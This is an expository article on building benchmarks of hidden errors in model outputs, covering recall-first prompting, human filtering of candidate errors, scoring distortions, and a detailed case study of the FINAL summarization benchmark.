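# Building benchmarks of hidden model errors with recall-first prompts and human filtering

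## Why lists of model errors are incomplete, and how the method tries to complete them

Language models make mistakes in the summaries, answers and code they write, and developers use other programs, often language models themselves, to catch those mistakes before anyone relies on the output. An error benchmark tests how well such a program, called a detector, does this. The benchmark consists of model outputs and a list of the errors in each one. These listed errors, called the gold list, count as the correct answers. The detector receives the outputs without the list and reports the errors it finds. Its score depends on how closely its reports match the gold list.

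People usually make the gold list of a model's errors by reading each output and writing down what is wrong, but they miss some errors. A hidden error is a real error that the existing labels do not record. One remedy is to have a language model propose every error it can and have people reject the wrong proposals. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, built FINAL, a benchmark of factual errors in summaries, partly in this way.

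### A summary and its errors

The same paper gives an example of what such a list contains. A source text reports that Philips sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, which drew the attention of the authorities. The police investigated for a month and concluded that Philips could carry on without restrictions. A summary of that text says that, after a record number of sales, Amazon was investigated for a month and the police ordered it to cease operations.

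The summary has three errors. It names the wrong company, reverses the outcome, and calls the sales a record. The rest is right: the police ran an investigation that lasted a month. The word "record" is the least obvious error because the source never mentions a record but doesn't contradict it either. In benchmarks like FINAL, any information that the source does not support is an error, even if it is true. For example, if the source refers only to "an asteroid", a summary that correctly names it as Ryugu contains an error. Other benchmarks measure outputs against medical knowledge or working code, so what counts as a real error depends on the benchmark's definition.

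An annotator could easily note the wrong company and the reversed outcome but miss "record". The gold list would then contain two errors, and the third would be hidden.

### How a missing entry distorts the scores

A detector's precision is the share of its reports that are real errors, and its recall is the share of the real errors that it reports. A detector that reports almost nothing can have high precision but poor recall, and one that flags every phrase gets the reverse. Evaluators therefore report both, often with their harmonic mean, the F1 score.

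Let R be the real errors in an output, G the gold list, and D the detector's reports. True precision is |D ∩ R| / |D| and true recall is |D ∩ R| / |R|. R is unknown, so evaluators substitute G and compute precision as |D ∩ G| / |D| and recall as |D ∩ G| / |G|.

Suppose an output has five real errors and the gold list contains three of them. A detector reports four errors, all real, but only two are on the list. It scores 50% for precision (2/4) and 67% for recall (2/3), while its true precision is 100% (4/4) and its true recall is 80% (4/5). A second detector that reports only the three listed errors scores 100% on both measures, although it found fewer real errors than the first.

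| Detector | Measured precision | Measured recall | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: four real errors, two of them listed | 50% | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Second: only the three listed errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

As long as every entry on the gold list is a real error, hidden errors can only lower measured precision, because a correct report of a hidden error counts as a mistake. Measured recall covers only the listed errors, so it is too low for a detector that does better on hidden errors than on listed ones, as the first detector does, and too high for a detector that misses the same errors people miss. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many errors in RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, have no label, so a detector that correctly flags them loses precision.

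The distortion can be large enough to reverse the verdict on a detector. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) had several people label chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5 as a detector on the same sections. The human labellers all agreed on 1,339 sections, and marked only six of those as containing an error. GPT-5 flagged five of the six, but its precision on the 1,339 sections was 2%. Medical experts then ruled on the disputed sections (adjudication). Measured against the resulting labels, the same GPT-5 output had a precision of 90%.

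That contrast is somewhat overstated. Requiring unanimity is strict because it drops every error that one labeller caught and another missed. The experts were also judging sections that GPT-5 had helped to select, and they read its comments before choosing a final label. Even so, someone who had only the first figure would have dismissed the detector.

### Why readers miss errors

Some labels come from projects that didn't need a full list of errors. The summaries in FINAL, for instance, come from a dataset made to study how human feedback helps repair summaries, where any single correction is useful. But people who try to find every error also miss some, even when they are skilled and have time. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review their own earlier annotations of translation errors. The translators added about three times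 as many errors as they deleted in one language pair, and four times as many in the other.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that programmers do no better. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but they still caught fewer of the bugs than language models did. The paper attributes this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

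Psychologists have studied closely how attentive readers miss a wrong word. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though many of them know it was Noah. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) asked 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a similar swap. They warned the students that some questions might have no answer and always offered "can't say" as an option. The students still answered about half of the faulty questions as if they were valid. In later experiments, with money at stake, the rate fell only a little. One explanation, called partial matching, is that people compare some parts of a sentence with what they remember and accept a close enough match. The wrong word has to be similar to the correct one, and in early experiments the illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses.

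Many model errors involve details closely related to the correct ones. In the example above, the source mentions Amazon in connection with the sales that prompted the investigation, so a reader who checks only the summary's general meaning finds nothing clearly wrong.

People may miss more errors when text is easy to read. *Is less readable liked better?*, a study of fonts in poetry, describes an experiment in which more people noticed the Moses error when the question appeared in a hard-to-read font, though it also cites conflicting findings. Language models write prose that is very easy to read. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) followed people who graded chatbot answers over three rounds. They report that the graders relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and so found well-formed wrong answers credible. The study is small and relies heavily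 on interpretation, but unlike the Moses experiments, it deals with text that models wrote.

Annotators may also miss errors because they are rare. Cecil and Freedman point out that the error in a long chatbot answer may be a single phrase among many correct or generic ones. People who search luggage scans or medical images miss more targets when targets are rare, and in some experiments rarity alone has raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or more. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward demanding more evidence before reporting a target, but no reliable change in how well searchers distinguish targets from everything else. If the same holds for reading, an annotator who has read twenty clean sentences will let a doubtful twenty-first pass, but this is a guess because the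 experiments used images. The shift was also smaller when searchers got no feedback after each trial, and annotators normally get none.

### Searching and checking

A reader searching the Philips summary for errors has to take each claim in turn, think of what could be wrong with it, compare it with the whole source and decide when to stop. A reader given the note "the summary calls the sales a record, but the source mentions no record" only has to check whether the note is correct. This can still be slow, because confirming that a text never mentions something can mean reading all of it, but the reader knows which word to check and when the check is finished.

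*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes an experiment based on this difference, giving the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". People wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and other people listed everything wrong with them. Without help, these readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time. When they also saw eight criticisms written by a model, they found it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, against 73% for the unaided readers, so the assisted readers were not just accepting whatever the model offered.

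The same difference appears in labelled photographs. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) deals with street scenes in which annotators draw a box around every pedestrian. Finding a pedestrian without a box is harder than finding a wrong box, because the inspector has to search everywhere outside the boxes rather than look inside one.

### The method in four steps

The method gives the search to a model and the checking to people.

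1. **Prompt for every possible error.** The instruction, a recall-first prompt, tells the model to report anything that might be an error, at the risk of many wrong reports.
2. **Collect the candidates.** A candidate is a possible error that nobody has checked yet. Some projects pool the model's candidates with those of human readers.
3. **Discard the false alarms.** People compare each candidate with the source, or with whatever else the benchmark takes as its standard, and keep only the real errors. This step is human filtering.
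4. **Merge the rest into the gold list.** Candidates that repeat an existing entry add nothing. The others are hidden errors that now have a label.

For the Philips summary, whose gold list has two errors, a model might report four possible errors: the wrong company, the reversed outcome, the unsupported "record", and the missing figure of 250,000 units. The first two are already on the list. The missing figure is not an error, since a summary may leave things out without being false. "Record" passes the check and becomes the third entry.

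The model proposes errors before people check them because checkers can remove a false alarm but cannot restore an error that nobody proposed. Suppose the model proposes a share *m* of the errors that the first readers missed, and the checkers rightly keep a share *k* of those. The gold list then gains *m* × *k* of the missing errors, so the gain cannot exceed *m*, however careful the checkers are. Low precision does less harm because the checkers can remove the false alarms. For example, suppose a set of outputs has ten hidden errors. A cautious prompt yields five candidates, four of them real, and a recall-first prompt yields 25, nine of them real. With perfect checking, the recall-first prompt adds five more errors to the list than the cautious one, but the checkers have to remove fifteen more false alarms. In practice, checking is imperfect. When Riley and colleagues planted false errors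 among the real ones, their translators deleted most of the false ones, but a few translators left many in place.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose their method after ruling out two alternatives. They expected further human labelling to find few new errors, because people had already labelled the summaries once, and they expected a model's unchecked reports to add many false errors to the benchmark. The first expectation may be wrong, since Riley's translators found a lot when they read their own work a second time. The second is better supported, since McAleese and colleagues found that longer lists of criticisms from a model cover more of the real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

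Cecil and Freedman describe their version as discovery followed by adjudication, and compare it to TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems in which human assessors judge what the competing systems have retrieved. All these versions produce a more complete list, but annotators must spend effort checking the candidates, and the gold list depends partly on the judgement of the model that proposed those candidates.

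## A worked case: the FINAL benchmark of errors in summaries

FINAL stands for Factual Inconsistencies Localization. Localization means identifying each error, not just deciding whether a summary has one. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reused summaries from DeFacto, an older dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with many summaries. They first rewrote the explanations as lists of separate errors. Then they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to look for errors missing from the lists.

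The detailed counts come from the September 2025 version of the paper. Peisakhovsky and colleagues published a later version in conference proceedings in July 2026, and its abstract gives the same main figures: over 1,000 annotated examples, four models tested and a best F1 score of 0.67.

### DeFacto, the starting point

Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) introduced DeFacto in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* to teach models to correct summaries. They took news articles from XSum, a widely used summarization dataset, and had an earlier model, PEGASUS, summarize each in one sentence. Models trained on XSum often add unsupported details because they learn from reference summaries that do the same. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of those references contain something the article doesn't support.

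Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared each summary with its article and decided whether the two were consistent. They explained their decision in their own words and picked a sentence from the article as evidence. If the summary was wrong, they wrote instructions for correcting it and corrected it themselves with as few changes as possible. For example, one summary says the BBC denied faking a scene with an iguana and snakes in *Planet Earth II*. The worker explained that the article never mentions *Planet Earth II* and wrote an instruction to remove the name.

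This procedure never required workers to list each error separately. They judged the summary as a whole, so one error was enough to decide their answer. Correcting the summary was more demanding, since the edited version was supposed to be free of errors, but most examples were each handled by only one worker. Workers earned $1.20 to $2.00 per assignment at a rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes for all the steps.

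Liu and colleagues collected two extra annotations for 100 of the examples to see how well workers agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any error, but only 0.19 on whether it contained an error that misrepresented the article rather than adding something new. This is low agreement for workers who had passed a qualification test and were judging single sentences.

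DeFacto has 2,561 examples, and the workers found at least one error in 71% of them. For FINAL, Peisakhovsky and colleagues randomly drew 1,650 of these examples, of which the workers had labelled 1,150 inconsistent and 500 consistent.

### Phase 1: from explanations to separate errors

One summary in the sample says that police arrested a 46-year-old man over the shooting of a security guard at a London Underground station. In one sentence, the DeFacto explanation lists the age, the victim's job and the location as errors. The researchers split that sentence into three descriptions, one for each error.

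Other explanations needed more work because they covered two errors at once. One worker noted that the article didn't give the "first names" of two footballers, which counts as two errors. Another, writing about a darts final, complained of information not found in the source, "e.g. BDO title, etc." The "etc." stood for a second error, the opponent's nationality, which the article never gives. Some objections were wrong. One worker rejected the phrase "the past decade" although the dates in the article supported it, and the researchers removed that entry.

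They analysed 400 of the inconsistent summaries, which contained 655 errors, to measure how much rewriting the explanations needed. For about 25% of the errors, the explanation needed no change, and for 49% it only had to be separated from the surrounding text. The other 27% needed harder changes, most often to make a vague explanation precise. In 17 cases (2.6%), the explanation omitted an error that was evident from the worker's instructions or corrected summary. Phase 1 therefore added a few errors to the list before GPT-4o was involved.

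The researchers also discarded 64 summaries that were almost entirely fabricated, since listing separate errors in them would have been meaningless. This left 1,586 summaries, of which 1,086 were inconsistent and 500 were consistent.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) considered the task too hard for crowdworkers. They confirm in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for the 2026 version that they annotated the examples themselves. One person annotated each example, which allowed them to cover more examples.

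### Why free-text descriptions

Earlier benchmarks recorded errors in more rigid forms. Some marked a span, a stretch of words in the output. In the Philips summary, an annotator could mark the unsupported record as "record", "record number" or "record number of sales". If a detector's span differs from the one in the gold list, a program comparing them finds only a partial overlap, although both refer to the same error. A span also doesn't explain what is wrong. If someone highlights "ordered by the police to cease operations", the mistake could be the order itself or the claim that the police gave it.

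Other benchmarks split the output into atomic facts, short statements that annotators mark as true or false. For example, "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is false, but the label doesn't show whether the company, the authority or the order is wrong. Several statements mention Amazon, so a single mistake about the company makes several of them false.

A free-text description, such as "the summary names Amazon where the article names Philips", avoids both problems because it identifies one error and explains it. This is useful for a gold list that is meant to be complete, because nobody can count the missing errors unless each entry describes exactly one error.

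The drawback is that two people rarely describe an error in the same words, so comparing a detector's list with the gold list takes judgement. Older detectors that produce spans or scores also need substantial changes before anyone can test them on FINAL.

### Phase 2: candidates from GPT-4o

While rewriting the explanations, the researchers noticed that DeFacto often omitted errors. In early trials, a language model used as an annotator also found many valid errors missing from the dataset. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4o a recall-first prompt and checked the candidate errors it returned against the articles.

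The researchers expected further human labelling to find little, but they did not test this, and DeFacto's figures give some reason to doubt it. If workers often disagree about whether a sentence contains any error, a second worker will probably find errors that the first one missed, although some of the disagreement comes from workers who flag errors that aren't there. They had also noticed some of the omissions themselves, which suggests that careful rereading by experts would have found more.

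Phase 2 raised the number of listed errors from 1,627 to 2,131, an increase of 31%. It also revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto's workers had labelled consistent. The researchers dropped 181 summaries from the benchmark because they could not decide whether a candidate in them was an error.

| Stage | Summaries with errors | Summaries without errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
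| Sample from DeFacto | 1,150 | 500 | 1,650 |
| After discarding 64 fabricated summaries | 1,086 | 500 | 1,586 |
| After moving the 128 summaries with newly found errors | 1,214 | 372 | 1,586 |
| After dropping 181 undecidable summaries | 1,121 | 284 | 1,405 |

The paper doesn't give the third row, but the simplest reading of its other figures implies that the researchers dropped 93 summaries with at least one confirmed error and 88 with none.

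The net rise of 504 errors, or 31%, may understate how many errors phase 2 added. The total of 2,131 covers only the 1,405 summaries that remained, while the 1,627 appears to cover all 1,586. If so, dropping the 93 summaries also removed the errors already listed for them. Faulty summaries had an average of 1.5 listed errors after phase 1, so the 93 would have had about 140. The remaining summaries would then have gone from about 1,490 listed errors to 2,131, a gain of roughly 640, or 43%. This is an estimate, and if the 1,627 already excludes the dropped summaries, the gain is exactly 504.

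DeFacto's labels look less accurate after excluding the 88 supposedly consistent summaries that the researchers could not resolve. Of the remaining 412, 128 had an error, or nearly a third.

The finished lists are also longer, averaging 1.9 errors per faulty summary instead of 1.5. About 45% of all summaries in FINAL have more than one listed error. The researchers set aside 140 summaries for development, such as choosing prompts, and kept 1,265 for testing.

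### How FINAL scores a detector

A detector receives an article and its summary and returns a list of error descriptions. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, then receives the summary, the gold list and the detector's list. It matches descriptions that identify the same piece of information as wrong, even if they give different reasons. It does not match a description that is too vague to identify one specific fact.

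In one example, a summary says that police in Peru clashed with squatters at a gold mine in the north of the country. The article doesn't support Peru, gold or the north, so the gold list has three errors. A detector also reports three: the north, gold, and the summary's failure to mention that one officer died and ten were injured. The judge matches the first two but not the third, because FINAL does not treat omissions as errors. The detector's precision and recall are therefore both 67% (2/3). If it had reported the gold mine twice, it would have received credit only once and its precision would have been lower.

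To test the judge, human annotators did the same matching on the development summaries, for four models and four ways of prompting them. On average, people agreed with 95% of the matches the judge made (its precision), and the judge made 92% of the matches people made (its recall). For every 100 human matches, the judge made about 97, because its extra matches largely offset the ones it missed. Scores over many summaries should therefore be close to those from human matching, even though some individual matches are wrong.

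The judge does not receive the article, so it cannot identify an unmatched report as a real error that the gold list lacks. A detector that finds such an error in FINAL therefore loses precision. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain unlabelled despite the second phase, and consider this a common problem in such datasets.

### The scores from 2024 models

The researchers tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, which had also proposed the candidates. The table compares two prompts, one that only asked the model to list the errors and one that also asked it to reason step by step.

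| Model | Plain: recall | Plain: precision | Plain: F1 | Step by step: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score, but only with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the same model missed about three quarters of the listed errors, although most of what it reported was right.

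Two methods that were more elaborate did no better on average. One split the summary into atomic facts and checked each. Its F1 averaged 0.55 across the four models, compared with 0.60 for step-by-step reasoning. The other first asked the model whether the summary contained any error and searched for errors only if the answer was yes. This lowered average recall from 0.57 to 0.42, because the models classified many faulty summaries as error-free at the first step.

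These results are now mainly of historical interest. There seem to be no published FINAL scores for newer models, and results on related tasks only loosely indicate how they would do. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) used long technical documents, each with an inconsistency inserted by experts, and GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), models had to decide whether each sentence of a dialogue summary contained a particular type of error. GPT-5 did reasonably well overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on some types and poorly on others. Neither result translates into an F1 score on FINAL, and both models date from 2025.

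### What the paper leaves unreported

The paper does not report how many candidates GPT-4o proposed or what share of them the researchers discarded. The added errors could have come from a thousand candidates or several thousand, and more candidates would have meant more work for the annotators.

The paper's agreement figures allow a rough estimate of the share of candidates that the annotators discarded. Two annotators independently checked GPT-4o's candidates for 150 examples. They agreed 87.7% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.731. Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so chance agreement was about 54%. If both annotators accepted a similar share *p* of the candidates, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 54% when *p* is about 65% or about 35%. So the annotators discarded either about a third of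 the candidates or about two thirds, but we can't tell which from these figures. The accepted candidates also include errors that were already on the list, so the share that added something new was smaller.

The paper doesn't report how many hours either phase took. The researchers did the work themselves, so there are no payments from which to estimate the time, as there are for DeFacto.

The researchers also did not reread a sample of the summaries without GPT-4o's candidates, so some of the gain may come from having experts recheck summaries that crowdworkers had checked for DeFacto. Nor did they repeat phase 2 with a precision-oriented prompt, which tells the model to report only errors it is confident about, so we can't tell how many of the added errors GPT-4o would have reported with that prompt too.

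## How the prompt makes a model report more errors

A model that checks a summary uses some threshold for how doubtful a claim must be to be listed as an error. A recall-first prompt should lower that threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, describes the benefits and drawbacks of lowering it.

### Suspicion and the threshold for reporting it

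Suppose a model gives every claim a suspicion score and reports the claims that score above a threshold. Errors tend to score higher than correct claims, but the scores overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are errors, and reports every claim that scores above a threshold. The scores of the 950 correct claims follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the errors have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. With a strict threshold of 1.5, the model reports half of the errors (about 25) and 6.7% of the correct claims (about 63). With a loose threshold of 0.5, it reports 84% of the errors (about 42) and 31% of the correct claims (about 293).

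The 17 extra errors therefore come with 230 extra false alarms, or about 13 per error. This ratio rises as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold slightly from *t* adds 19 × e^(1.125 − 1.5*t*) false alarms per extra error, where 19 is the number of correct claims for every error. That is about 6 at the strict threshold and 28 at the loose one.

A prompt can also make the model better at telling errors from correct claims, for example by getting it to compare each claim with the source more carefully. In the theory, this moves the two groups of scores further apart. If the mean score of the errors rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the strict threshold catches as many errors as the loose one did before, without raising more false alarms than it did before.

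| Mean score of errors | Threshold | Errors reported | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 (strict) | 25 | 63 | 50% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 (loose) | 42 | 293 | 84% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 (strict) | 42 | 63 | 84% | 40% |

Under these assumptions, a lower threshold always raises recall and reduces precision. If a new prompt raises both recall and precision, it must have improved the model's ability.

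The theory is an idealization, because a language model listing errors doesn't print a score for every claim. Some errors also don't look suspicious to the model. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. One file referred to a directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected to this, but OpenCode, an AI coding tool, mentioned the same directory while praising the file's folder structure. An error like that has a very low score, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag most of the correct claims.

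The same paper attributes the differences in recall between AI reviewers to effort, because Codex, which had the lowest recall, often wrote a single dismissive sentence. But OpenCode and Claude wrote substantial reviews and still had recall of only 3.9% and 3.2%, so getting a model to write more would not have been enough to make recall high.

### The wording of FINAL's prompt

In their published prompt for finding hidden errors, Peisakhovsky and colleagues first tell GPT-4o that the summary is inconsistent with the text. They then give FINAL's definition of an error and ask GPT-4o to list every error separately, with the shortest stretch of words that contains it and a brief description. Two worked examples follow, and then the new article and summary.

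One example is a summary about a fatal house fire. It has two errors, a suspected crime and a location in east London, neither of which is in the article. The other example is a summary about a campaign to buy a wood, and it has four errors. It adds an acreage, gets the sum of money wrong, names a county where the article names the wood, and says the campaign has already launched when it hasn't. Many readers would accept the last error, so listing it shows the model that small discrepancies count.

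The researchers also wrote ordinary prompts for testing detectors on FINAL. One of these has the same examples and much of the same wording as the recall-first prompt, so the differences between the two show what might make GPT-4o report more errors.

| | Recall-first prompt | Ordinary prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the summary | It is inconsistent with the text | No statement |
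| Answer for a summary without errors | No such option | "None" |
| Examples | One with two errors, one with four | The same two, plus a summary without errors |
| Omissions | No mention | The model should ignore them |
| Form of each entry | Exact words and a description | A description |

A model told that the summary is faulty, and given no "None" option, will probably report its strongest suspicion even if that suspicion is weak. The examples have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends varied examples so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Every example in FINAL's recall-first prompt has at least two errors, so a model could easily infer that every summary does. That would be a flaw in an ordinary detector, but it helps when people will check the results.

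Leaving out the warning about omissions is harder to justify. Omissions were among the most common false alarms in FINAL's tests, even though the prompts told the models to look only at facts in the summary. Without the warning, models probably report more omissions, which are never errors under FINAL's definition.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues describe the prompt as explicitly putting recall ahead of precision, but the printed text has no such instruction. It also has no request for doubtful cases and no mention that people will remove the false alarms. Either the printed version is incomplete or the researchers relied on the features in the table. Anyone who copies the printed prompt will be using a milder one than the paper describes.

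The prompt's opening statement was also often false. If the researchers used the printed prompt for every summary, they told GPT-4o that summaries were inconsistent even when DeFacto's workers had found nothing wrong with them. At least 284 of these summaries still had no listed error at the end.

### When a strict prompt makes more sense

Other projects have told their models to report errors more cautiously. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether counts of errors in documents help an AI agent choose training data for language models. It used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to list factual errors. The paper prints the prompt, which told Gemini to list only errors it was confident about because "false positives are worse than false negatives". Gemini had to quote each wrong passage and explain why it was wrong, and it could return an empty list.

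Gemini listed no factual errors in 72% of about 4.5 million documents. With such a prompt, an empty list means only that the model found nothing clearly wrong. Missed errors do little harm when the counts only help to rank documents, but a gold list made this way would omit many errors.

Cecil and Freedman also used a cautious prompt in their medical study, telling GPT-5 that errors were fairly rare and that it should "be very confident" before reporting one. FINAL's opening statement is almost the reverse, telling the model to expect an error.

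A strict threshold can also be the right choice for a benchmark. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents that operate a phone recover from mistakes. Each test restores the phone to the moment of the first error in a recorded attempt and lets an agent continue from there. For the larger of their two sets of recordings, Lim and colleagues used Gemini Flash 3.0 to locate the first error. The model went through up to ten screenshots at a time and proposed errors, with instructions to judge conservatively and to forgive a first harmless wrong tap. It then checked each proposal against the screen that followed.

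On human-annotated recordings, this procedure had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 50.8%. The check contributed little, since the proposals alone had a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 51.6%. The model therefore never proposed most of the errors that the procedure missed.

Lim and colleagues accepted this because a missed error only loses them a test case, while a false label would make every later experiment start from the wrong place. But a missed error can also give the wrong starting point, if the model misses the first error in a recording and reports a later one. Their general reasoning is still sound, because no person checked the labels in the larger set, so a false alarm would have gone straight into the benchmark.

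Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula that covers both situations. They work at OpenAI on a model that reviews code, and they want each comment to be worth a developer's time. Let *p* be the probability that a reported error is real, *S* the cost that catching it saves, *V* the cost of checking the report, and *F* the damage a false alarm does. The expected value of the report is

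*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

which is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). A large *F*, as in AndroidFlux, calls for near certainty. In FINAL, people remove most false alarms before they do any damage, so *F* is close to zero and the condition becomes *p* > *V*/*S*. If one more real error on the gold list is worth 20 checks, the model should report anything with more than a 5% chance of being an error. If each false alarm also did damage worth 10 checks, the bar would rise to 37%.

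In the example with 1,000 claims, a claim exactly at the strict threshold has a 14% chance of being an error, and one at the loose threshold has a 3.5% chance. The loose threshold is therefore worthwhile only if finding one more error is worth about 29 checks. How much of annotators' time a check takes is a separate question, but the formula shows why the same model can need opposite instructions for different uses. OpenAI also sets different goals for different uses. Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in the reviewer that developers use, while the automated checks that OpenAI runs when it trains models to write code are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible.

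### Indirect tests on FINAL

Peisakhovsky and colleagues published no scores for the recall-first prompt itself, but they tested two of its features together. They gave each model summaries known to contain errors and asked it to reason step by step and list the errors. In a second version of the prompt, they stated that the summary was inconsistent and removed any option to answer "None". The table shows the effect of these two changes, and of adding worked examples to a plain prompt.

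| Model | Hint: recall | Hint: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.26 → 0.44 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.57 |

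The paper concludes that the hint raises recall but significantly lowers precision. Average precision clearly fell, from about 0.72 to 0.67, but the gain in recall is unclear because the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. For every 100 listed errors, GPT-4o found about four more and raised about eight more false alarms, while Gemini 1.5 Pro found no more errors and raised about nine more false alarms. When a classifier, rather than the gold list, marked which summaries were faulty, the hint left average recall unchanged.

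Even GPT-4o's gain is doubtful. The gold list includes errors that GPT-4o proposed after reading the same kind of hint, so the list may favour what GPT-4o reports when it gets one. But the experiment may also understate what the hint can do. All the models were already reasoning step by step, which the recall-first prompt doesn't ask for, and any real error missing from the gold list counts as a false alarm.

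The examples had larger effects, but the direction depended on the model. GPT-4o and Claude reported more of the listed errors and were less precise, as if they had lowered their threshold for reporting an error. Gemini and Llama reported fewer and were more precise. Since the examples included a summary without errors, some models may have learned mainly that small discrepancies count, and others that an empty list is acceptable. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers wrote two versions of each prompt and used whichever worked better for each model. Still, it shows that a prompt that makes one model report more errors can make another report fewer.

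Examples gave GPT-4o higher recall than step-by-step reasoning did (0.56 against 0.51), so a recall-first prompt built on examples was a reasonable choice for that model. It would have been a poor choice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because step-by-step reasoning raised that model's recall to 0.67.

Averaged over the four models, recall was 0.41 with the plain prompt, 0.47 with examples and 0.57 with step-by-step reasoning. Precision was about 0.61, 0.64 and 0.64. With step-by-step reasoning, the models found many more errors without losing precision on average. A lower threshold for reporting errors can't explain this, so the models seem to have become better at recognizing errors. This improvement raised recall far more than the hint did.

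The models also identified more of the faulty summaries when asked to list the errors than when asked whether the summary was consistent, yes or no. The researchers counted a summary as inconsistent if the list had at least one entry. The yes/no answers were more precise, but the lists had the better F1 score. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes the model analyse the text more thoroughly. The model may also judge each claim separately when it lists errors, so that a single doubtful detail is enough, but judge the summary as a whole when it answers yes or no.

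The two-step method, in which a model first judges whether a summary has errors and searches for them only if it answers yes, gives a rough estimate of this effect. If that search worked as well as a direct one, skipping the summaries judged error-free missed about 20% of the errors GPT-4o would have found and about 30% of those Llama would have found. A project that wants hidden errors should therefore ask the model to list errors for every summary, including those that look fine.

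### Searching more than once

A project can run several searches and pool the results instead of lowering the threshold of a single search. One way is to have the model check each claim separately, so that it can't skip any. On FINAL, this gave a lower average recall than a single step-by-step search (0.48 against 0.57), and Gemini's recall was only 0.30. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because the model first had to answer yes or no for each claim and give a description only if the answer was no. The same kind of question made the models cautious about whole summaries.

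Automated code reviewers divide the work by type of error instead. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) uses many specialized prompts to look for security problems, pools the findings, and then has the model remove any it considers unreasonable on a second look. Anthropic says its Code Review product works similarly, with several agents that each look for a different class of problem and a further step that filters out false alarms. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a system that uses prompts designed for precision and combines several language models to cover more of the possible issues. A benchmark project could search for errors in these ways but have people do the filtering.

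Running the same prompt several times is simpler still. If each run has a 50% chance of finding each error, and the runs are independent, five runs find 97% of the errors on average. Real errors differ in difficulty, which reduces the gain from extra runs. If half of the errors have a 90% chance of being found in each run and the other half 10%, one run still finds 50% on average, but five runs find only about 70%, because they mostly find the same easy errors again. Each run also adds new false alarms.

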